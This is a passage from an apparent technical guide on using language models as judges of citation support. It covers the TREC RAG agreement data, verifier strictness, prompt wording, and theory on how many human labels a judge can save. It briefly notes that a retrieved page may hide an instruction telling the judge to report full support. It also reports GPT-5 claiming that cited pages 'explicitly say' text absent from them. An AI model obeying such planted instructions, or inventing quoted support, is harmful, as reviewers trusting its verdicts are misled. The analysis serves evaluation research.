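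| Second opinion | First grader saw GPT-4o's grade? | Match with GPT-4o | Match with first grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | no | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 31% (kappa −0.03) |
| Independent person | yes | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | kappa 0.60 | kappa −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | kappa 0.46 | kappa −0.06 |

The independent person agreed more with the model than with the first human grader. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge model can be a reliable alternative to people.

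The human graders' low kappas do not measure how well two people usually agree, because the sample included only pairs on which GPT-4o and the grader had differed and left out the 56% on which they agreed. A second opinion that matched one of them therefore had to contradict the other.

If the grades that GPT-4o and the first graders shared are all correct, and the independent person is right about the rest, then GPT-4o graded about 78% of the from-scratch pairs correctly (the 56% where the two agreed, plus 51% of the remaining 44%), and the first graders about 70%. These are rough estimates, and both are probably too high because a person and a model can make the same mistake. They also depend on one person's opinion.

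That person was the most generous grader, giving half of the disputed pairs "full support". GPT-4o and Llama graded about half as partial support, and the first graders graded 47% as no support. GPT-4o therefore looks lenient in the earlier table partly because the first graders were strict, and some of its partial grades may have been too harsh.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* describes mistakes by both human graders and GPT-4o. The human graders missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and the singer Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, and GPT-4o correctly found full support. Human graders also seem to have relied on what they already knew. One marked a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup as fully supported, although nothing in the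 passage backs it up. GPT-4o correctly rejected that citation.

GPT-4o confused terms with similar meanings, such as "police" and "security specialists". It sometimes overlooked the end of a long sentence and marked the whole sentence as supported. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared a theme with the claim but confirmed none of it.

Human labels also contain errors, so a judge that disagrees with a single grader is not necessarily wrong. A test of a judge is more informative if two people grade each pair and a third resolves their disagreements.

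### Why partial support is the hardest grade

In 83% of the from-scratch disagreements, one of the two grades was partial support. This is partly because partial support is the middle grade. A grader who is slightly too strict or too generous will give a partly supported claim the wrong grade, whereas a fully supported claim can only be graded too low.

The definition of partial support adds to the difficulty because it doesn't specify how much of a claim counts as "some of the information". One answer says that Swift became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices" as she matured. In the cited passage, a source says she is "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o graded this as partial support, since the passage confirms one of the two descriptions. The human grader chose no support, perhaps because the passage doesn't mention her choices, which are the main point of the sentence.

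The line between partial and full support depends on how much a reader may infer. Another sentence says that Swift, at 20, dated the 17-year-old actor Taylor Lautner, and that the relationship was controversial because of the age difference. The passage gives both ages and says the relationship was "possibly illegal in many states", but never uses the word "controversial". GPT-4o graded the support as partial. The human grader chose full support, and the organisers agreed.

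Under the contest's definition, "no support" means the passage is completely irrelevant. A judge that takes this literally will rarely give the grade, because search systems seldom retrieve a passage with no connection to the claim. This may help explain why GPT-4o gave it half as often as people did.

A finer scale does not remove the problem. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, GPT-5.4 and two of the researchers rated the same 50 citations from 1 to 5. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, typically 1 and 2, and the two people disagreed with each other in the same way. Both scores count as "no support", so separating them added disagreement without changing the result. Splitting sentences into single claims before grading, as in the German example, is more promising.

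### Five verifiers, one set of answers

If judges differ in strictness, the share of bad citations in a set of answers will depend on who measures it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured the size of this effect. They had four open models answer questions about the scientific literature, both on their own and inside two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. They then ran five automatic checkers, which they call verifiers, on the same answers:

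- **AttrScore-3B**, a small model that Yue and colleagues trained to check attribution.
- **OpenScholar's own judge**, which reviews citations after the agent has written its answer.
- **GPT-4o**, prompted as a judge.
- **RAGAS**, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems.
- **DeBERTa-NLI**, an entailment model of the kind described in the first section.

The share of citations classified as unsupported ranged from about 3% with AttrScore as the verifier to about 18% with DeBERTa. For each system, the strictest verifier classified three to six times as many citations as unsupported as the most lenient one did.

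The researchers also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people labelled as supported or not. In the table, recall is the share of supported pairs the verifier passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported pairs it rejects. The false fail rate is 1 minus recall, and the false pass rate is 1 minus specificity.

| Verifier | Recall | Specificity | Area under the curve |
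|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.88 (0.84–0.93) |
| OpenScholar's judge | 0.50 | 0.92 | yes/no verdicts only |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | yes/no verdicts only |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |

AttrScore accepted almost half of the bad citations, while DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the good ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that strict verifiers have high rejection rates largely because they wrongly reject good citations.

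The SciFact error rates cannot apply to the agents' answers, although the direction of that argument is sound. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75% of good citations and 97% of bad ones. At those rates it would reject at least 75% of any set, but it rejected no more than about 18% of the agents' citations. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o should have rejected at least 54%, but it rejected about 7% in a sample of 300. Error rates from one collection of claims and sources can therefore be badly wrong for another. The agents' claims probably stay closer to the wording of their sources than SciFact's claims do, which makes good citations easier to recognise.

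GPT-4o was lenient in the TREC study but strict on SciFact, where it rejected more than half of the supported pairs. The two tests used different prompts, grades and subject matter, so a judge's strictness depends on the whole set-up, not just the model.

Three of the verifiers give each pair a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The last column of the table shows the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap almost entirely. On these pairs, the three verifiers were about equally good at telling good citations from bad, even though their recall ranged from 0.25 to 0.90. Much of the difference between them therefore comes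 from their thresholds, which a developer can set using human labels.

Different thresholds do not explain everything. Goo and colleagues compared the three scoring verifiers on 300 cited sentences from the agents' answers. Their published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 sentences as unsupported, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two verifiers' total:

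| Verifiers | Flags from each | Shared flags | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o flagged 20 sentences and AttrScore flagged 13, but GPT-4o passed eight of the 13 that AttrScore flagged. The verifiers therefore disagree about which citations are the worst, as well as about how many to reject.

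The same measure for supported citations is 0.90 to 0.96, but high values are easy to reach when each verifier passes most of the sentences. The figures for flags are imprecise because there were so few flags; for AttrScore and GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Nobody labelled these 300 sentences by hand, so it is also unknown which verifier's flags were right.

Two verifiers can report similar rates of bad citations and still flag different sentences, which matters most for tools that act on single citations. Rates from different papers are not comparable unless the papers used the same verifier in the same way. For example, cutting off long passages after a fixed length raised the apparent share of unsupported citations severalfold.

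### Topical overlap mistaken for support

GPT-4o's tendency to give partial credit for a shared theme also appears in much newer models. Verma tested for it by altering about 2,000 real legal citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Some alterations replaced the cited case with one from a different document, some replaced it with another case cited nearby, and some changed only the page number. The judge models then read the text of the new case or page. When only the page number was changed, the new text usually concerns the same dispute and often the same law, but does not support the claim.

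Fourteen model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the wrong citations to cases cited nearby, an error that could be tested only in the court opinions. They caught 37% to 61% of the citations to wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

Some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim by chance, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels on 84% to 88% of a small sample, and that much error in the labels cannot explain a miss rate of around half. But the test was deliberately hard because it used citations to the wrong page in the right case, so these rates do not predict how often a judge will err on ordinary AI answers.

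AttrScore's scores show the same weakness on a continuous scale. Goo and colleagues gave it passages that came from the same research paper but did not answer the question, and these averaged 0.20. SciFact's non-supporting passages, which are on the claim's exact topic, averaged 0.50, close to the 0.54 that supporting passages received in the research-paper data. The bad citations in a test set therefore need to be on topic, because random or loosely related passages will make a judge look better than it is.

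### Evidence from memory

A judge may also approve a claim by relying on outside information, correct or not, that the cited page lacks. The errors Verma reports are of this kind. The Kumar experiment in the previous section showed the opposite problem, in which relying on outside information can lead a judge to reject correct answers.

One of his altered citations is attached to the claim that courts must analyse a company's statements in context. He changed the page number in the cited opinion from the correct 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said that the page "explicitly says" something very close to the claim, but the page contains no such words.

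For about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly stated text that was not there. It may have been recalling other parts of well-known opinions or inventing a justification, and Verma's test cannot show which. Either way, the explanation is dangerous because it will convince a reviewer who doesn't open the source.

A simple text search, without a language model, could catch many of these errors. Most of the altered citations accompanied a verbatim quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted text appears nowhere on the cited page. The search would also flag some valid quotations with small changes, so a failed match is better used as a reason to check the citation again than as a final judgment.

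A retrieved page can also contain instructions aimed at the judge, such as a hidden line telling it to report full support.

### Sensitivity to wording

Verma next rewrote his prompt to target these faults. He told the judge to check that quoted words appear on the page, to look for support for the specific claim and not just the topic, and to say that the page "expressly states" something only if it does. He also included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

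All fourteen configurations caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. They also rejected more valid citations. These are the results for court opinions from three of them:

| Judge | Wrong pages caught, before and after | Valid citations rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% |
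| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% |

Verma concludes that the new prompt makes the models more sceptical overall, not more selective. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash but too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the valid citations. In 13 of the 14 configurations, the detection rate for wrong pages in opinions rose more than the false alarm rate.

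Whether that is a good trade depends on how many citations are bad. Suppose 10 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. With the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about two more of them and wrongly reject about 22 more of the other 90. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch one or two more and wrongly reject about one more.

Prompt wording also affects small specialised models. Goo and colleagues tried two prompts with AttrScore on the 208 SciFact pairs. Their own prompt had a recall of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.66 and 0.33 for a standard prompt. On 802 new pairs, their prompt still had the higher recall (0.94 against 0.87), but the standard prompt had the higher kappa (0.57 against 0.38). Because the prompt with the best kappa on one sample may not have the best kappa on another, a developer who tries several prompts should set aside some labelled pairs to test the chosen one.

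### Changing verdicts

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair when given the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely word, but a model that runs on a provider's servers can still vary. Goo and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0 but treated it as non-deterministic, and they saved its verdict on every citation so others could audit the results.

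Verdicts that change when the judge grades the same citation again do little harm to an average if they change in both directions. They are a bigger problem for a tool that deletes or flags single citations, and for a comparison between two systems with nearly equal scores. A developer can measure how often this happens by grading a sample twice and counting the verdicts that change. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces this variation but does not correct errors the judge makes every time, such as accepting a page because it is on the right topic.

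## Why the judge should be more capable than the model it grades

A developer has to choose a judge before knowing which errors it will make. Capability ordering, the rule that the judge should be more capable than the answering model, is a common guide to that choice. The rule has two senses:

- **General sense:** the judge is the stronger model overall, as measured by benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and so on.
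- **Task sense:** the judge is more accurate at grading support than the answering model is at citing correctly. If 95% of the answering model's citations support their claims, the judge must grade more than 95% of the pairs correctly.

A public leaderboard is enough to check the general sense, but the task sense needs human labels.

### What the guides recommend

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises, "Use the most capable model to grade if you can", but does not compare the judge with the answering model. A developer whose answers already come from the most capable model would therefore follow this advice by having that model grade itself. OpenAI also lists failing to calibrate automatic scores against human ones as a common mistake.

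The hamel.dev practitioners' guide *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) recommends starting with the most capable models and looking for savings once the judge agrees well with people. It measures agreement by the share of good outputs the judge passes and the share of bad ones it rejects, on labelled examples set aside for testing. General capability therefore guides only the initial choice of judge, and the final choice depends on how well the judge matches the labels.

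A comment in the sample code of Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends grading with a different model as best practice, with no requirement that it be stronger. The code below the comment uses Claude Opus 5 both to answer and to grade. In an earlier Japanese edition, *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, Claude Sonnet 4 grades the larger Claude Opus 4. Only the RAG example in Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* uses a stronger judge, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet grading answers written by Claude 3 Haiku.

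### A judge that does worse than passing everything

Suppose an answering model produces 1,000 citations, of which 950 support their claims. The judge passes 90% of the good citations and catches 80% of the bad ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Not supported | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 135 citations, but only 40 of them are bad. It reports a pass rate of 86.5%, but the true rate is 95%. It grades 895 pairs (89.5%) correctly, while a program that passed every citation without reading it would grade 95% correctly. The judge could have these error rates even if it were a much stronger model than the one that wrote the answers, so it can meet the rule in the general sense but not in the task sense.

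A judge fails in the task sense when its errors outnumber the bad citations, which happens when most of its flags are wrong. The bad citations it misses count equally toward both totals, so it fails if it wrongly flags more good citations (95 here) than it catches bad ones (40). To pass with the same 80% detection rate, this judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than 40 of the 950 good citations, a false fail rate below about 4%.

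The same judge does better when grading a weaker answering model, because there are more bad citations to find. The table keeps the judge's error rates fixed and changes only the number of good citations per 1,000. The last column gives the largest share of human labels the judge could save, which the next part explains.

| Good citations | Judge passes | Correct grades | Flags that are right | Labels saved, at most |
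|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 620 | 86.0% | 84% | 50% |
| 800 | 760 | 88.0% | 67% | 43% |
| 950 | 865 | 89.5% | 30% | 20% |
| 990 | 893 | 89.9% | 7% | 5% |

The share of correct grades rises down the table, but the judge becomes less useful. The judge is more capable in the task sense only when the answering model produces fewer than about 889 good citations per 1,000. A developer who upgrades the answering model but keeps the same judge can therefore pass that threshold without noticing, especially if the dashboard shows only agreement.

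A judge that is not more capable than the model at this task can still help people find errors. People who checked only the 135 flagged citations would find 40 of the 50 bad ones, while checking 135 citations at random would turn up about seven bad ones. The judge's weakness matters more when a program deletes flagged citations automatically or when someone reports the judge's pass rate as the system's score.

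### How many human labels a judge can save

Human labels can correct a biased pass rate. People grade a small random sample, the judge grades that sample and many more pairs, and a formula uses the judge's errors on the sample to adjust the overall pass rate (a later section gives the calculation). The judge's purpose is then to reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction (one that gives the right answer on average over repeated samples) can save more than half the labels.

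The limit depends on the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. Write 1 for a supported pair and 0 for an unsupported one, and let b be the share of supported pairs. A single label then has a variance of b(1 − b), and an estimate of b from n labels has a variance of b(1 − b)/n. If ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts, ρ² is the share of the variance in the labels that the verdicts predict. With an unlimited supply of free verdicts, the best correction has this variance:

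(1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b) / n

Using a judge reduces the number of labels the developer needs for a given precision by a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can reduce it further if people label a random sample and the method uses only the labels and verdicts. Even with more verdicts, the reduction cannot exceed ρ², because verdicts contain no information about the part of the labels that the judge fails to predict.

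In the example with 950 good citations, the variance b(1 − b) is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Among the 865 citations the judge passed, 98.8% are good, so the variance is 0.0114. Among the 135 it flagged, 70.4% are good, so the variance is 0.209. The weighted average is 0.0380, about 80% of the original variance, so ρ² is about 0.20. Estimating the share of good citations to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 456 labels without the judge and 365 with it.

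Dorner and colleagues derive the limit of one half with calculus, but counting is enough to derive it for a judge that only passes or flags. Let c be the share of all pairs that are bad and caught, m the share that are bad and missed, w the share that are good and wrongly flagged, and r the share that are good and rightly passed.

1. The judge is no more accurate than the answering model, so its errors (m + w) are at least as many as the bad citations (c + m). Therefore w is at least c.
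2. The judge is right at least half the time, which the theorem also assumes, so r + c is at least m + w. Since w is at least c, r must be at least m.
3. The variance left among the flagged pairs is cw/(c + w). Because w is at least c, this is at least c/2. For the same reason, the variance left among the passed pairs, rm/(r + m), is at least m/2.
4. The total left is therefore at least (c + m)/2. Since c + m is the share of bad citations, this equals (1 − b)/2.
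5. Dividing by the original variance, b(1 − b), shows that at least 1/(2b) of it remains. That is never less than half, so ρ² is never more than half.

If 95% of the answering model's citations are good, the exact limit on savings is 1 − 1/1.9, or 47%. A judge would reach this limit if, among 1,000 citations, it caught all 50 bad ones and wrongly flagged 50 good ones. The judge in the example grades the same answering model but saves only 20%.

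The limit on label savings rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many errors as there are bad citations could save up to three quarters of the labels, and one that makes a fifth as many could save up to nine tenths. Real judges can save far less. GPT-4o met the task sense of "more capable" on the TREC pairs that people graded from scratch, yet the formula gives a saving of only about 17% if partial support counts as a pass, or 22% if only full support does.

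Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 and human experts chose between chatbot answers. The possible saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Replacing the judge's yes or no with a probability increased the saving in every case, but it was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. This is a reason to keep a citation judge's numerical score if it has one.

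A grader can agree with people often and still save no labels. Suppose a program flags 50 of the 1,000 citations at random. It reports the right pass rate, 95%, and on average it grades 90.5% of the pairs correctly, more than the judge in the example. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so it saves no labels, and the developer could not know that its pass rate was right without labelling pairs. On balanced accuracy, the measure Kumar and colleagues used, the random program scores 0.50 and the judge 0.85. Dorner and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy, unlike agreement, guarantees a minimum correlation with the truth for a given share of good citations.

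### How a judge can reverse a ranking

The judge in the tables above underrates the better answering models but still ranks all the models correctly, because its error rates are the same for each. A judge that makes more errors on one model than on another can rank them in the wrong order.

Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the judge has no answer key and marks other models against its own answers. For example, the judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets those 80 and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 more.

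| | Truly correct | Correct where the judge is wrong | Wrong in the same way as the judge | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 15 | 5 | 85 |

A model loses a point when it gets a question right and the judge gets it wrong, and gains a point when both make the same mistake. So if several models know everything the judge knows and more, the best of them gets the lowest score.

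The researchers reproduced this reversal on MMLU with GPT-4, which answers 84% of the questions correctly, as the judge. It ranked Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of Sonnet with some of the wrong answers corrected. With ten real models and Llama 3 70B as the judge, the ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed, because real models rarely answer correctly every question that a weaker model does.

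A less accurate judge can rank models better than a more accurate one if its mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes. In another test, an artificial judge gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it ranked the models in almost perfect order. Accuracy therefore matters less for ranking than whether the judge's errors affect every model equally.

A judge can agree closely with people and still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 95% of the pairs from each model, its score could be five points too high for one model and five points too low for another, so only a gap of more than ten points would guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that a guarantee would then require agreement above 99% for every model. This is the worst case, and the TREC results in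 the previous section show that a judge's rankings are usually much better.

A citation judge reads a passage instead of consulting its own answer, so the yes-or-no example does not apply to it directly. But a reversal is still possible if a better answering model writes claims that are harder to check. Suppose model A mostly paraphrases its sources, while model B combines facts to infer new ones, as in the George Harrison example. The judge passes 98% of the good citations for plain claims, 60% of the good citations for inferred claims and 20% of the bad citations:

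| | Good, plain | Good, inferred | Bad | True share of good citations | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 90.2% |
| Model B | 700 | 250 | 50 | 95% | 84.6% |

These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o made this kind of error on the claim about Taylor Swift and Taylor Lautner. The best argument for a more capable judge is that one able to follow such inferences would not make this error. A developer can check for the problem by comparing the judge's false fail rates on plain and inferred claims, or its rates for each answering model.

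### Judges that mark by their own answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another public leaderboard. They chose the most accurate model from each company or model family as a judge and used its answers as the key for marking the other models.

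Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate. A model wrongly gains a point when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and wrongly loses one when it is right and the judge is wrong. A weak model makes many mistakes that the judge might share and is seldom right when the judge is wrong, so it tends to gain more points than it loses. A strong model tends to lose more than it gains because it makes fewer mistakes and is more often right when the judge is wrong.

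When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and judges considerably inflated the scores of some models from their own company.

Errors also overlapped more between accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models that shared a company or design. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one reduces the number of errors, but if the answering model is also strong, the two models are more likely to share the errors that remain. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each combination of judge and graded model against correct answers.

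The judges in this experiment had no evidence beyond their own answers, so if they did not know a fact, they could not recognise the right answer. A citation judge can check a claim against the cited passage, even if it could never have produced the claim itself. The experiment therefore does not show that a weaker citation judge will underrate a stronger answering model.

The difference disappears if the judge ignores the passage and relies on memory, as GPT-5 may have done with the altered legal citations. Even a judge that reads carefully may misread a passage the same way the answering model did. Multiple-choice tests are not a basis for estimating how often this happens, because they measure shared gaps in knowledge, not shared errors in reading.

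The limit on saving labels is more general because Dorner and colleagues assume nothing about how the judge reaches its verdict. It applies to citation judges that read the evidence and to poorly instructed human graders.

### Whether good answerers make good judges

In its general sense, the rule assumes that a model's skill at other tasks predicts its skill as a judge. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models on mathematics, general knowledge and writing tasks. Each judge answered the questions itself and decided whether three other models' answers were correct. Models that answered better usually judged better too, which supports the rule.

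The link was much weaker for individual questions. The researchers tested whether a judge was more likely to grade an answer correctly when it could answer the question itself. After accounting for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and task, and never reached 0.5. They conclude that picking the top model on a benchmark does not guarantee a reliable judge.

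That conclusion is fair, but the weak correlations do not undermine the overall trend. They come from comparing the questions that one judge can and cannot answer, while a developer compares different judges. A stronger model could be the better judge on every kind of question and still show a weak correlation within its own results.

The judges' leniency is more relevant to citations. All 11 graded more answers as correct than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Greater size did not make a judge stricter. The three most lenient included Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest models in the study, while the small Gemma 3 4B was in the middle. These judges had no source to consult, so the figures do not apply to a citation check.

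Giving each judge its own answer as a reference made its judging skill match its answering skill much more closely. It also improved the judges that answered more than half of the general-knowledge questions correctly. But it makes them the kind of judges Kim and colleagues studied, which mark down a better model for knowing more than they do. When a judge grades a citation, the cited passage is a better reference than the judge's own memory.

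### When no stronger judge exists

A judge cannot be generally more capable than the model it grades if that model is already among the strongest available to the public. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's model and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places later that month. A developer whose system runs on either model can, at best, use a judge of equal capability.

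Small gaps on the index are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154.0 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals for the newest models are similarly wide, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is stronger.

Which model leads also depends on the benchmark. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of professional work but found it poor at software engineering. Lee reports a similar pattern for its predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, with a mathematics score of 170, a record at the time, but a software score of 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Neither mathematics nor software engineering is close to deciding whether a paragraph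 supports a sentence, so these rankings don't show which of two leading models is the better citation judge.

A judge can be better at its task than the answering model is at its own without being a stronger model, because the two jobs differ. The answering model has to search, read many documents, write a report and keep track of which source each fact came from. The judge only has to compare one claim with one passage. Dorner and colleagues make an exception for cases where judging is much easier than the task. In those cases, a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, even for a leading model. A judge only as capable as the answering model, or even the same model, could then be accurate enough, although a model grading its own answers may favor them.

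The judge has an easier job than the answering model, but that does not always make its grades reliable. As the answering model improves, its bad citations become rarer, and the remaining ones are probably subtler than those it learned to avoid. The judge then needs a very low false fail rate just to keep its wrong flags from outnumbering its correct ones.

Whether a judge makes fewer errors than the model it grades can depend on what counts as a pass. Zhang and colleagues report that 98% of GPT-5.4's claims had at least partial support and 76% had full support. Suppose those figures are correct and a new judge catches 80% of the failures. If partial support counts as a pass, the judge makes fewer errors than GPT-5.4 only if it wrongly rejects less than about 1.6% of the good claims. If only full support counts, it can wrongly reject up to about 25% of them.

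## Whether checking citations needs the most capable judge

The argument against requiring a judge more capable than the answering model is that the judge has an easier job. It is given the claim, the source text and written instructions, so it needs little knowledge of the subject, and capability beyond a modest level of reading skill should add little. Kumar and colleagues found that showing judges the source mattered more than which of three differently priced judges read it, which is consistent with this argument.

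The argument assumes that the reading is easy, but an example in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for checking support, shows why it may not be. A model summarises an interview by writing that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence makes four claims. In the transcript, the expert says airlines can control labour problems but concedes that they can't control the weather, so the claim that experts disagree about the weather has no support. To notice this, a judge has to separate the claims and combine remarks by two speakers.

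### Eight judges and one report

Leung, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested the argument on citations in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). They generated a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Some edits changed a date or reversed cause and effect, and others replaced the citation with one to a page on the wrong topic. One claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited calculus textbook describes it as infinite.

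Onweller and colleagues' parser found 624 claim-citation pairs in the report. Eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered yes or no to whether the cited page is relevant to each claim and whether it supports the facts. For the Taylor series, the page is relevant but doesn't support the facts. To produce the labels, six models first graded every pair. A person then reviewed all 1,248 decisions, confirming the 870 on which the six models agreed and settling the other 378.

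The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are right) with recall (the share of good pairs that it passes):

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

The judge in the first section's table had 76 correct passes, 5 false passes and 4 false fails, so its F1 is 152/161, or 0.94. Leung and colleagues also report pass-rate drift, the judge's pass rate minus the true one, which is positive when the judge is too lenient overall.

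These are the results for factual support. The costs are relative to the cheapest judge, at June 2026 prices. The last three columns follow from the published F1 scores, kappas and share of supported pairs, and are accurate to about a point.

| Judge | Cost | F1 (95% interval) | False pass rate | False fail rate | Drift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 3% | 32% | −4 |
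| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 2% | 37% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 10% | 19% | +5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 5% | 33% | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 11% | 19% | +5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 14% | 18% | +8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 2% | 45% | −7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 2% | 47% | −7 |

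The most expensive judge has the highest F1, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite comes within 0.03 of it at about a twenty-seventh of the price, and scores higher than Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the intervals overlap. Leung and colleagues conclude that a citation judge doesn't have to be the most expensive model.

The judges differed more on relevance:

| Judge | F1 | False pass rate | False fail rate | Drift, in points |
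|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 12% | 14% | −9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 24% | 15% | −7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 6% | 22% | −16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 5% | 25% | −19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 8% | 29% | −21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 6% | 30% | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 9% | 39% | −29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 1% | 46% | −36 |

F1 is a poor measure here because 79% of the pages are relevant. A program that called every page relevant would score 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges. Kappa, which would be 0 for that program, still puts GPT-5-mini first (0.64) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 last (0.32).

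The gap between those two may have little to do with ability. Under the prompt, the judge has to decide both whether the page covers the same topic and whether it provides supporting information. A page that contradicts the claim is relevant by the first test but not by the second, and this report has many such pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have applied the second test. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements about relevance among the models that produced the labels to the same overlap.

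### Equal F1, opposite errors

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1 on factual support, 0.671 and 0.670. Of the roughly 115 supported pairs, GPT-5.4-mini passes about 94 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 63. Of the 509 unsupported pairs, GPT-5.4-mini passes about 71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 10.

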